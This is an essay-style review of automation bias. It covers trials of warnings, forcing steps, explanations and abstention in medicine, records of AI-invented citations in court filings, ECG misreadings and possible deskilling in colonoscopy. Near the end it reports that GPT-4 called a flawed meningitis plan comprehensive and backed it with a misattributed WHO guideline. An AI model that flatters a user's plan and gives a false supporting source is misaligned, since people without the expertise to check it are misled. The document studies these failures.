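A checking procedure would at least tell them what to do, but it must cover more than opening the right reference, which was often not enough for the students in the prescribing experiment. They also needed to compare the page with the patient's details, which requires domain knowledge. (The Pakistani group has since tested a behavioural nudge on 72 AI-trained physicians, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.)

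Gaube and colleagues propose having users practice on selected cases that show a system's strengths and weaknesses. This seems more promising than a lecture or learning on the job, because a trainer can include enough errors to reveal a pattern and explain each one immediately. Including cases the AI gets right would help users learn when to accept its advice. Gaube and colleagues leave open how to design this training. Trainers would have to test users on new cases to make sure they had learned more than the answers to the practice cases. Trainers would also have to revise the practice cases when the system changed, since a doctor who had learned to spot GPT-4o's mistakes might check for the wrong ones in its successor.

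## Trials of changes to how advice is shown and checked

Unlike training, a change to the screen reaches everyone who uses the system, including patients who would never take a course. It won't help them all equally, though, because most of these changes give users something more to read or think about, and users differ in what they can do with it.

### Warnings about individual answers

The Pakistani researchers who planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations have since tested a way to help doctors notice such errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, describes the trial. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations.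 The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

The rating was the average confidence of three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. According to the trial's registration, the light would be red if the average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

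Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. In the same research group's earlier trial, which used ChatGPT-4o, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. The cues may therefore recover about half of such a loss, but this is unconfirmed because no group in the 2026 trial received error-free advice. That trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so either could have produced the gain.

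The average covers both flawed and correct recommendations, and very different responses could produce almost the same result. Here are two invented examples.

| Effect of the cues | Flawed advice | Correct advice | Average if half the advice is flawed | Average if 10% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch more errors | +15 points | No change | +7.5 points | +1.5 points |
| Doctors catch more errors but also reject good advice | +20 points | −5 points | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |

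In the second example, the cues raised scores in the trial but would lower them in a hospital, where far fewer recommendations are wrong. Reporting results separately for flawed and correct advice would show which example is closer to the truth.

The researchers also planned to test whether the cues' benefit depended on doctors' experience. With 72 participants, they would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the benefit differed by about 18 points between the more and less experienced halves of the group. All the doctors had taken at least ten hours of AI training, so the result may not apply to untrained staff, let alone patients.

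### When the rating is wrong

A rating from other AI systems is also AI advice and can be wrong. This may have been less likely in the trial than it would be in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating the altered recommendations, and a model is more likely to flag a diagnosis it would never have given than a mistake of its own. The other two models come from different companies, which should help, but they were probably trained on much of the same medical text and may have some of the same gaps.

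Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a simplified light turns red on 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and is green otherwise. Only about 2.4% of the green answers are wrong, so users have good reason to be less careful with them. The invented novice normally gives up 70% of his right answers when the advice is wrong. Suppose he now gives up 40% when the light is red and 90% when it is green. He is then right on 30% of the AI's errors, compared with 18% without the light, but on only 6% of the errors with a green light.

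If the light turned red on only 30% of the AI's errors, he would be right on 15% of them, which is worse than having no light. In this example, the light has to flag at least 40% of the errors before it helps him catch more of them.

An expert can dismiss a mistaken green light if she has her own reason to doubt the answer. A novice often has only the light to rely on, so the accuracy of the rating matters more to him. The registered rule limits false reassurance by requiring all three models to be completely confident before the light turns green. But if most answers end up orange, users will learn very little from the light about which ones to check.

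### Requiring the user's own answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice, such as requiring them to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues found that such steps reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did.

People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy demanding thought, benefited the most. This makes sense because people can complete the forcing step without thinking carefully. Someone who types a guess just to reach the next screen has no reason to defend it when the AI disagrees. The step could therefore widen the gap between careful and careless users even if it helps both.

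Buçinca and colleagues also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A hospital that chose the design its staff preferred might therefore pick the less safe one. A company with a public chatbot would face even more pressure to drop the step, since its users can switch to another one.

Later experiments were less encouraging. Whether advice came before or after the user's own answer made little difference to final accuracy in the dermatology experiment or to how often breast radiologists followed altered advice. Perhaps recording an answer first isn't enough, and users also need help comparing it with the AI's.

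### A system that compares its reasoning with the clinician's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis of a case with a physician's. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases. Some analysed each case themselves, then gave the system the case and their answers, while others saw the system's analysis first. The system could then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

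Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that could be chance. The physicians who went first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis. Some of their improvement may have come from having a second look at the case, because no group reconsidered its answers without AI. Still, physicians in the earlier American trial had gained only 2 points from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases, so the built-in instructions probably helped. (The later participants had also used chatbots more.)

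Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when they saw the AI's advice before giving their own answer. This is only limited evidence against asking for the user's answer first. If seeing the advice first makes people follow it more closely, it will raise their scores when the advice is good and lower them when it is bad. The trial mostly measured the benefit of good advice, because the AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors. Among physicians who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Years of experience made no significant difference to overall scores, but nobody tested whether experience protected physicians in cases like the 12 where scores fell.

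The trial also showed a problem with giving the AI the physician's answer. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 14 cases where the physician had answered first, but in only one where the AI had answered first. The AI seems to have anchored on the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them.

An AI that sees the physician's answer before analysing the case would do most harm to physicians whose first answers are wrong. Suppose a junior doctor lists three benign causes of double vision, and the AI returns the same three with supporting evidence. She will reasonably feel more confident, although the AI has mostly repeated her own view. A specialist who had listed stroke would be harmed much less. To prevent this, the system should analyse the case before it receives the physician's answer,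 but show its analysis only afterwards. That would keep the two opinions independent without giving the physician extra work.

### Explanations that radiologists can check

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. 101 US radiologists typed their own diagnoses for 20 real cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. They worked either without AI or with one of the three kinds of advice.

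| What GPT-4 gave | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first choice | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

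Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors. It may have helped compared with the ranked lists, but radiologists followed the model's wrong answers about 30% of the time whether they saw step-by-step reasoning or a single diagnosis.

Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a single diagnosis may have come from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step, which could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who followed it by up to 5 percentage points. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. But that comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice mattered most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still found a benefit. The experiment is better evidence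 that step-by-step reasoning produces useful advice than that it helps people reject bad advice.

The radiologists may not have checked GPT-4's reasoning closely either. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning contained errors, they accepted it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when both were right (90.8%). They seem to have judged the diagnosis mainly against the scan and their own knowledge.

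The high figure for ranked lists is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind that eye and tumours in her liver. GPT-4's step-by-step answer correctly identified a melanoma that had spread from the eye, but its list put another spreading cancer first and left out melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can make a list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The list for the man with double vision was incomplete in the same way. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so some of the gap between 80% and 30% may reflect which mistakes the radiologists happened to see.

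Step-by-step reasoning worked better than lists for both general radiologists and specialists reading cases in their own field. Lay people may well respond differently. In the dermatology experiment, wrong AI advice tended to harm their performance more when it came with written reasons, perhaps because they lacked a radiologist's knowledge of which conditions can look alike.

The two experiments differ in whose verdict the model explained as well as in users' expertise. In the dermatology experiment, GPT-4V had to justify another system's verdict, whereas here GPT-4 explained its own. Giving the same explanations to radiologists and lay people would isolate the effect of expertise. For now, the claim in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias seems right, even for professionals.

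### Withholding doubtful advice

If a system detects that an answer is probably wrong, it could withhold the answer (called abstention) instead of showing it with a red light. This removes the risk that the user will follow the bad advice, but leaves them to decide without help.

The invented novice and expert show why this suits some users better than others. The figures below are for the AI that is right 90% of the time, and they assume that both users are as accurate as usual on the questions where it abstains.

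| Effect on accuracy | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| The system withholds a wrong answer | +42 points | +25.5 points |
| The system withholds a right answer | −32 points | −7.5 points |
| Share of withheld answers that must be wrong to break even | 43% | 23% |

The novice gains more than the expert when the system withholds a wrong answer, but also loses far more when it withholds a right one. A system should therefore abstain more readily for an expert. If 30% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, withholding them would make the expert about 2 points more accurate on those questions and the novice about 10 points less accurate.

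In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether withholding AI advice on some decisions changes how people respond to later advice. The 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the explanations for the advice. The system gave some participants no advice on two randomly chosen decisions and gave the rest advice on all eight. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

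Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be chance. People's self-rated skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy on the decisions did not.

The confident participants seem to have grown tired of constant advice. Acceptance fell over the experiment among those who always received it, but not among those who sometimes received none. Confident participants also reported about 20% less mental effort when the system sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues present this reduced effort as the explanation, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. They found no sign that more disagreement from the AI made confident people less receptive. They checked this because the AI sometimes recommended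 a different option to people who always received advice, even when their own was just as good, which could have irritated them.

All of the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. With a system that makes mistakes, the same change could make overconfident people easier to mislead. Abstention may help keep experts from ignoring a reliable system, but the experiment didn't test whether it helps anyone catch errors.

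### Telling users about a system's weaknesses

Developers can also describe a system's limits before people use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). In October 2025, 418 UK adults each received one of five introductions to an image classifier, then rated how much they trusted its judgments of 15 skin lesions. The most candid introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the classifier's judgment of that lesion.

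Describing this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect on trust in individual verdicts, compared with an introduction with no examples. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference.

The set of 15 lesions that people saw seemed to matter much more. It explained about 31% of the variation in how closely trust in the verdicts matched the classifier's performance, while the introductions added about 3%. This could happen even if nobody noticed how good the predictions were, though Ventura and colleagues take it as a sign that people did. If everyone reported 70% trust whatever they saw, people would look perfectly calibrated if the classifier was 70% accurate on their set, and 20 points off if it was 90% accurate. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which suggests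 that much of the 31% came about in this way.

Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 lesions, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which verdicts were right. The experiment recorded ratings rather than decisions, so it does not show whether the candid introduction would have changed what people did about a suspicious mole.

Users who are told that blurred photographs cause errors must still judge whether their own photograph is too blurred. A check that needs no medical knowledge would be more useful. For example, the system could ask the user to take three photographs and warn them if the classifier's results differ. This check would miss errors that the classifier repeats every time.

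### Adapting advice to the user's expertise

A system could give experts and novices different versions of its advice if their needs differ. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that junior clinicians benefit from assertive guidance, while experts prefer suggestions. In their own study, 16 clinicians used a system called AICare to assess risks in kidney disease and pregnancy. Juniors used it to structure their analysis, while seniors examined its data more actively and tried to find fault with its reasoning.

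Assertive guidance may help juniors adopt right answers, but its confident tone could also make wrong ones harder to reject, and juniors are already the most easily misled. AICare raised clinicians' confidence without a clear change in their accuracy. The added confidence is harmless if they had been too unsure before, but otherwise leaves them overconfident.

A system must also work out who is an expert, and each method has weaknesses:

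- Users can state their own level, but Wolczynski's experiment shows that people's opinion of their skill and their actual skill can affect their behaviour quite differently.
- A hospital login can supply a job title. This is more reliable, but expertise is narrow. The heart specialist who reassured the man with double vision would have counted as an expert.
- A chatbot can infer expertise from a user's vocabulary, although people with long illnesses often learn the terms, and anyone can paste in a hospital letter.
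- A test on cases with known answers measures skill directly, but takes time and gives rough results. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, about 13% of people who are right 60% of the time will pass, and about 7% of people who are right 85% of the time will fail.

Inferring expertise from vocabulary is particularly risky when experts are rare. Suppose 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 health users are doctors, and it correctly recognises 18 of them. If it also mistakes 5% of the other users for doctors, 49 lay people will get the doctors' version of its advice. They will make up almost three-quarters of the users who get that version.

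Mistaking a novice for an expert does more harm than mistaking an expert for a novice. An expert who gets the novice's version has to read more than she needs and may find it patronising. A novice who gets the expert's version may miss a warning or a plain instruction to seek help. In the abstention example, treating the novice as an expert lowers his accuracy on the withheld questions by about 10 points, while treating the expert as a novice lowers hers by about 2. When a user's expertise is unclear, the system should therefore treat the user as a novice. It should also let users see and correct how it has classified them, and give everyone the same urgent safety advice.

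### Review by a more expert person

None of these remedies gives users knowledge they lack. A more expert reviewer can supply it, but a consultant spending five minutes on each of 1,000 cases would need about 83 hours.

The benefit a hospital gets from that time depends on whether the reviewer sees the AI's advice. Suppose the invented novice answers 1,000 yes-no questions with the AI that is right 90% of the time, and the invented expert then answers them separately.

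| | Expert sees the AI's advice | Expert does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Both are wrong, so nobody notices | 39 | 23 |
| They disagree, so someone must investigate | 185 | 258 |
| Expert's own answer is wrong | 108 | 150 |

Hiding the AI's advice from the expert exposes about 15 more errors, because she then repeats fewer of the AI's mistakes. It also creates about 73 more disagreements with the novice, which would take about six hours to settle at five minutes each. Always taking the expert's answer would save that time but barely reduce errors. Without the AI she would be wrong on 150 questions, compared with 154 for the novice with it, so the benefit comes from working out who is right when they disagree.

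Experiments support the concern about shared errors only indirectly. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, so a senior reader who sees the same suggestion as a junior is a weak safeguard. Working as a crew didn't help in the flight simulation either, but crew work differs from having a senior colleague check finished work. None of the trials of warnings, forcing steps or explanations included a senior reviewer. A useful trial would give juniors some wrong advice, send their answers to seniors with or without that advice, and record how many errors remained and how long the review took.

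Reviewing only some cases would take less work, but if novices choose which ones, they will send the cases they are unsure about and keep the ones where wrong advice has convinced them. The hospital could instead use the red and green light from the earlier example and review only the red cases. That would mean reviewing 170 of the 1,000 cases, including 80 of the AI's 100 errors. The other 20 errors would have a green light and go unreviewed, so the hospital would also need to check a random sample of green cases to find out what the light was missing.

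## Records and surveys of real use

Records of real use contain mostly errors that are easy to recognise, because somebody has to notice an error before anyone can record it. In an experiment, by contrast, the researchers already know which advice was wrong.

### Invented citations in court filings

One of the fullest records is a list of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began the list in April 2025 and had found 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. Coverage is best for the US because US court records are easier to get.

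Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. In Australia, a research centre's separate database has 295 cases of AI misuse, 81% of them by people without lawyers, according to Hindustan Times' *Why using chatbot as your lawyer is risky move*.

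The worldwide quarterly count may now be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. But he often adds decisions late, so the third-quarter figure will probably rise. His total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases on the list dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older.

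Legal training matters less for catching an invented case than for catching most other legal errors, because anyone can search for the case name and find no match. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations and 20% were false quotations. Users could have caught both kinds, nearly three-quarters of the errors, by looking up the source. Another 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, which take more knowledge to detect.

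The list therefore shows that hundreds of lawyers failed to make a simple check, but it shows much less about whether legal training protects people from bad legal reasoning. A Washington state judge described a filing, probably written by a chatbot, that cited the law accurately, though none of it was relevant to the case (Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload*). A lawyer would be more likely than a lay person to notice that problem, but a list of invented material would normally not include such a filing.

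### Why the counts can't give error rates

People representing themselves have about 1.5 times as many US entries as lawyers. Working out which group makes mistakes with AI more often would also require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

Stanford researchers have estimated part of this. In Santa Clara County, California, 72% of complaints from people representing themselves and 34% of those from lawyers showed signs of AI use in 2026, according to Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts*. (A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit.) Suppose those percentages applied to every filing in the country. The comparison would still depend on how many documents each group files:

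| Share of all filings by people representing themselves | Their AI-assisted filings compared with lawyers' | Their error rate compared with lawyers' |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 times as many | 0.7 times as high |
| 16.8% | 0.4 times as many | 3.5 times as high |

The 16.8% figure, from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), is the share of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases, in which someone represented themselves. Neither row is a valid estimate, since both apply one county's complaints from 2026 to decisions from the whole country over several years. But they show that the same counts can make people without lawyers look either safer or much more dangerous than lawyers.

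The estimates of AI use are also uncertain. The researchers' own account, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings with known hallucinations and filings from before ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that detectors wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers more often, which could inflate the estimate for people without lawyers.

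Shah and Levy used a detector on 200 federal complaints from each year and found AI text in 1.0% in 2023 and 18.0% in early 2026. The public archive they used contains too few documents from people without lawyers to study that group separately and reliably.

The chance that a mistake reaches the list may also differ between the groups. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discusses AI use more than in passing. New York judges have avoided imposing large fines on non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). If some judges also let non-lawyers' invented citations pass without comment, the list will undercount their mistakes.

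Comparing AI systems would be even harder, because Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT appeared most often, but products sold specifically to lawyers appeared in roughly 30 to 40 entries.

### Ignorance of AI as a stated cause

Some court decisions record what the user knew. Michael Cohen, a disbarred lawyer who once worked for Donald Trump, used Google Bard to find cases that might help end his court supervision early. Bard invented three. Cohen said he had thought it was a "super-charged search engine" and didn't know it could make up cases. He sent the three cases to his lawyer, who put them in a court filing unchecked after a misunderstanding about who was supposed to check them. Another of Cohen's lawyers discovered the mistake.

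Cohen had legal training but lacked AI literacy, while the lawyer who filed the motion had the training and the duty to check. In March 2024 the judge declined to punish Cohen, partly because he was no longer a lawyer and had not known the risk. Charlotin's list classes him as someone representing himself, although a lawyer filed the motion, so its split between lawyers and people representing themselves is imperfect.

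In *Dukuray v. Experian*, a woman representing herself cited three nonexistent cases. According to Charlotin's summary, the court only warned her, partly because she probably didn't know about AI's risks. DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America* quotes another user, who told Reuters, "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first."

These explanations are plausible, but people who cite invented cases have a reason to claim ignorance, since courts may then treat them more leniently. Ignorance also doesn't explain why someone keeps making the same mistake. In one Wisconsin appeal, the other side pointed out that a woman had cited invented cases, and she replied by citing eight new cases, four of which also appeared to be fictitious.

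Lawyers' mistakes more often involve a failure to check. In a 2024 Australian case, a lawyer admitted that he had not verified a list of legal authorities produced by an AI tool in his practice software. The regulator later barred him from running his own practice and required two years of supervision. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, found that 90% of the firms involved in such US cases up to October 2025 were solo or small practices. Lawyers at these firms may have fewer colleagues to check their work, but we can't say they are more error-prone without knowing how many AI-assisted documents small firms file.

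### Wrong heart readings that doctors accepted

Medical records can show what happens to patients after a doctor accepts a wrong reading. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity, and many ECG machines add a computer's interpretation. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients, all of which a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation.

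The computer was wrong on 442 of the ECGs (19%), which came from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the ordering physician failed to correct the error, according to the study's abstract, reproduced on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) report in *Black Box Warning* that about 10% of patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots. If that percentage refers to all 382 patients, about 38 people were affected. Drugs that prevent clots can cause serious bleeding.

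This is stronger evidence of harm than a simulated reading experiment, because the patients and treatments were real. It is also more encouraging about human checking than some of the experiments. Physicians caught the error for about three-quarters of the patients, whereas very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The physicians may have done better partly because they could also consider symptoms and earlier tests, and because some of the computer's errors were easy to see.

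The 24% isn't an estimate of *w* in the simple model, because some of the physicians might have misread the ECG without the computer. The figure also combines physicians with different amounts of training, so it can't show how much expertise helped.

Bogun and colleagues looked only at ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so they could find false alarms but not missed cases. Paul Kligfield, a cardiologist quoted by NewYork-Presbyterian, warned that misses can also happen if no experienced cardiologist looks at the trace. In general practice, there may be no cardiologist to check it. *Can we trust our ECG machines?*, a commentary in a cardiology journal, suggests that many primary care doctors still rely on the computer's reading despite its well-known inaccuracy.

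### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A doctor who can recognise errors today may be less able to do so after years of relying on AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI that marks possible growths on the screen raises this rate. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which the rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another with 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed or died of bowel cancer.

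A Polish study published in 2025 looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after they began using it routinely. The adenoma detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. That would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000.

The study's design can't establish deskilling, although many people have taken this result as proof of it. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it. Detection might have fallen for other reasons, such as a heavier workload or a change in which patients came. The detection rate without AI differed by 20 points between the two randomised trials, so the mix of patients and doctors can matter a lot. Doctors may also have used AI on patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in the others.

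Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors might have changed their habits without losing skill. Someone used to seeing marks on a screen may search less thoroughly when the marks are absent. A reminder or a few days' practice might fix that, while a loss of skill would probably take longer to reverse. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to include clinics that never introduced AI for comparison and follow doctors for some time after they stopped using it.

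Sánchez classifies the result as a signal, which seems right. It gives hospitals good reason to measure what their doctors can do without AI, though it is a poor basis for predicting how much skill those doctors will lose.

Deskilling also wouldn't necessarily leave patients worse off overall. Suppose doctors find adenomas in an extra 14.4% of patients when they use AI, as in the first trial, and skill loss lowers their detection rate by 6 percentage points when they don't. More patients would have an adenoma detected overall as long as doctors used AI in at least 29% of colonoscopies. With the smaller gain of 8.8 points from the second trial, the minimum would be 41%. This assumes that the loss of skill doesn't also reduce detection with AI, which it could if doctors stopped searching for growths the AI had missed.

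### Skill loss when the software stays the same

A hospital may test an AI system with its staff once and rely on the result for years. If the staff lose skill, their use of the system can become less safe even though the software never changes.

The table follows the invented expert from the simple model, who uses an AI that is right 90% of the time. As her skill declines, she defers to the AI more. The figures for her decline are invented.

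| | At first | Later | Later still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 85% | 75% | 65% |
| Chance of adopting right advice when wrong (*c*) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Chance of giving up a right answer for wrong advice (*w*) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Overall accuracy with AI | 89.2% | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 59.5% | 30% | 13% |
| AI errors that get past her, per 1,000 cases | 41 | 70 | 87 |

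She misses more than twice as many of the AI's errors, but her overall accuracy falls by only about one percentage point because she also accepts more of its good advice. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would see little reason for concern until the system failed or was used on an unfamiliar kind of patient. Without the software, her accuracy would be 65%, down from the 85% she started with.

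If the AI became more accurate over the same period, the total number of errors could still fall. The hospital could slow the decline by having doctors handle some cases without AI. Those cases would show whether the doctors' unaided accuracy was falling. To find out whether doctors were deferring to the AI more, the hospital would also need to include some cases where the AI was known to be wrong. A trainee who had always worked with AI might start closer to the last column than the first, and the hospital would have no earlier score for comparison.

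### What surveys of use leave out

Surveys are more useful for estimating how many people use AI than for finding errors. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals reported using general-purpose AI tools at work. It also cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (usually law students working at firms) said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Neither figure shows how often users checked the AI's answers.

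OpenAI's count of the people who ask ChatGPT about health has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show how much they know about medicine, whether they check the answers or whether they see a doctor afterwards. To learn which users are at risk, a survey would have to ask about all three and report the answers by education or health literacy (the ability to find and understand health information).

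People who say they check AI advice may not check it well. The students in the prescribing experiment who opened the right page but missed the danger could truthfully have said in a survey that they had looked the drug up. A patient might ask the same chatbot whether it is sure and count that as a check.

Acting on advice without seeing a professional isn't always a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a rash, and 400 decide not to see a doctor. If 390 of those 400 have a harmless rash, they have saved themselves a trip, while the other ten have missed treatment they needed. A survey that reported only that 40% stayed at home would not show how many were in each group. The Oxford trial avoided this problem by using scenarios for which doctors had already decided the right course of action, but its participants were not dealing with real illnesses.

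### Injuries and errors that nobody reports

Individual reports of harm give more detail but seldom separate the effect of the user's knowledge from other causes. A doctor's reassurance also played a part in the case of the man with double vision. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* describes a lawsuit in which an insurer alleges that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. That is one side's claim about why she acted, and a better-informed client might still have wanted to reopen the case.

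In the ECG study, some patients received drugs because their doctors did not correct a wrong reading. But a doctor might miss such an error through haste as easily as through lack of training. An incident report that recorded only "failed to check AI output" would not show which was the cause. It would also need to include the user's training, their experience with the task, and how busy they were.

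Users who can't recognise an error also won't report it. Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, in a patient with HIV. The plan recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks, although a randomised trial had found that this increased deaths. It also favoured treating raised pressure in the skull with drugs, but doctors should drain fluid instead. The plan could look thorough to a non-specialist.

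Asking another model did not help. GPT-4 called the plan comprehensive and, when the doctors questioned the timing of the HIV drugs, wrongly cited World Health Organization guidelines in its support. It acknowledged the higher death rate only after they mentioned the trial. A doctor who didn't know about the trial could have asked for a second opinion, received a reference and seen nothing to report. (These were 2023 models and no real patient was involved, so the example shows how an error can stay hidden, not how often current chatbots make one.)

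Under-reporting can make the safest users appear to have the most problems. Suppose 1,000 experts and 1,000 novices each receive one wrong answer and, as in the simple model, about 60% of the experts and 18% of the novices still get the question right. If only these people recognise the error, and one in ten of them reports it, the experts file about 60 reports and the novices about 18, even though the wrong answer misleads about 400 experts and 820 novices. A developer who relied on the reports might fix the errors that specialists notice and overlook those that mislead everyone else.

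Law may have such a detailed record of lay people's mistakes with AI because the other side in court has a strong reason to look up every citation. When a patient follows a chatbot's advice at home, no opponent checks it. If the patient gets worse, they may blame the illness rather than the advice, and the doctor who eventually treats them may never ask about the chatbot.

Bogun and colleagues found hidden errors by rereading the ECGs themselves. The 92 patients whose physicians had not corrected the computer's mistake would probably never have appeared in a voluntary reporting system. Hospitals could do the same with AI advice by having specialists review a random sample of cases, including those in which the user and the AI agreed. Hospitals would need to record the advice, any first answer from the user, and the final decision.

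## What laws and standards assume about users

Regulators can't watch every user check every answer, so they base rules on things they can verify in advance, such as a job title, a training record or the information on a screen. These rules depend on assumptions about who will catch an error, some better supported by evidence than others.

### AI literacy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. According to the European Commission, Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original wording, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 4*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who use AI on their behalf.

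The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider what their staff know and have been trained to do. EU lawmakers argued that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

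The old wording didn't guarantee a result either, but it directed employers towards one. Under the new wording, a hospital could more easily comply by running a course that didn't work. However, nobody had established what level was sufficient, and no trial has measured how much AI training helps.

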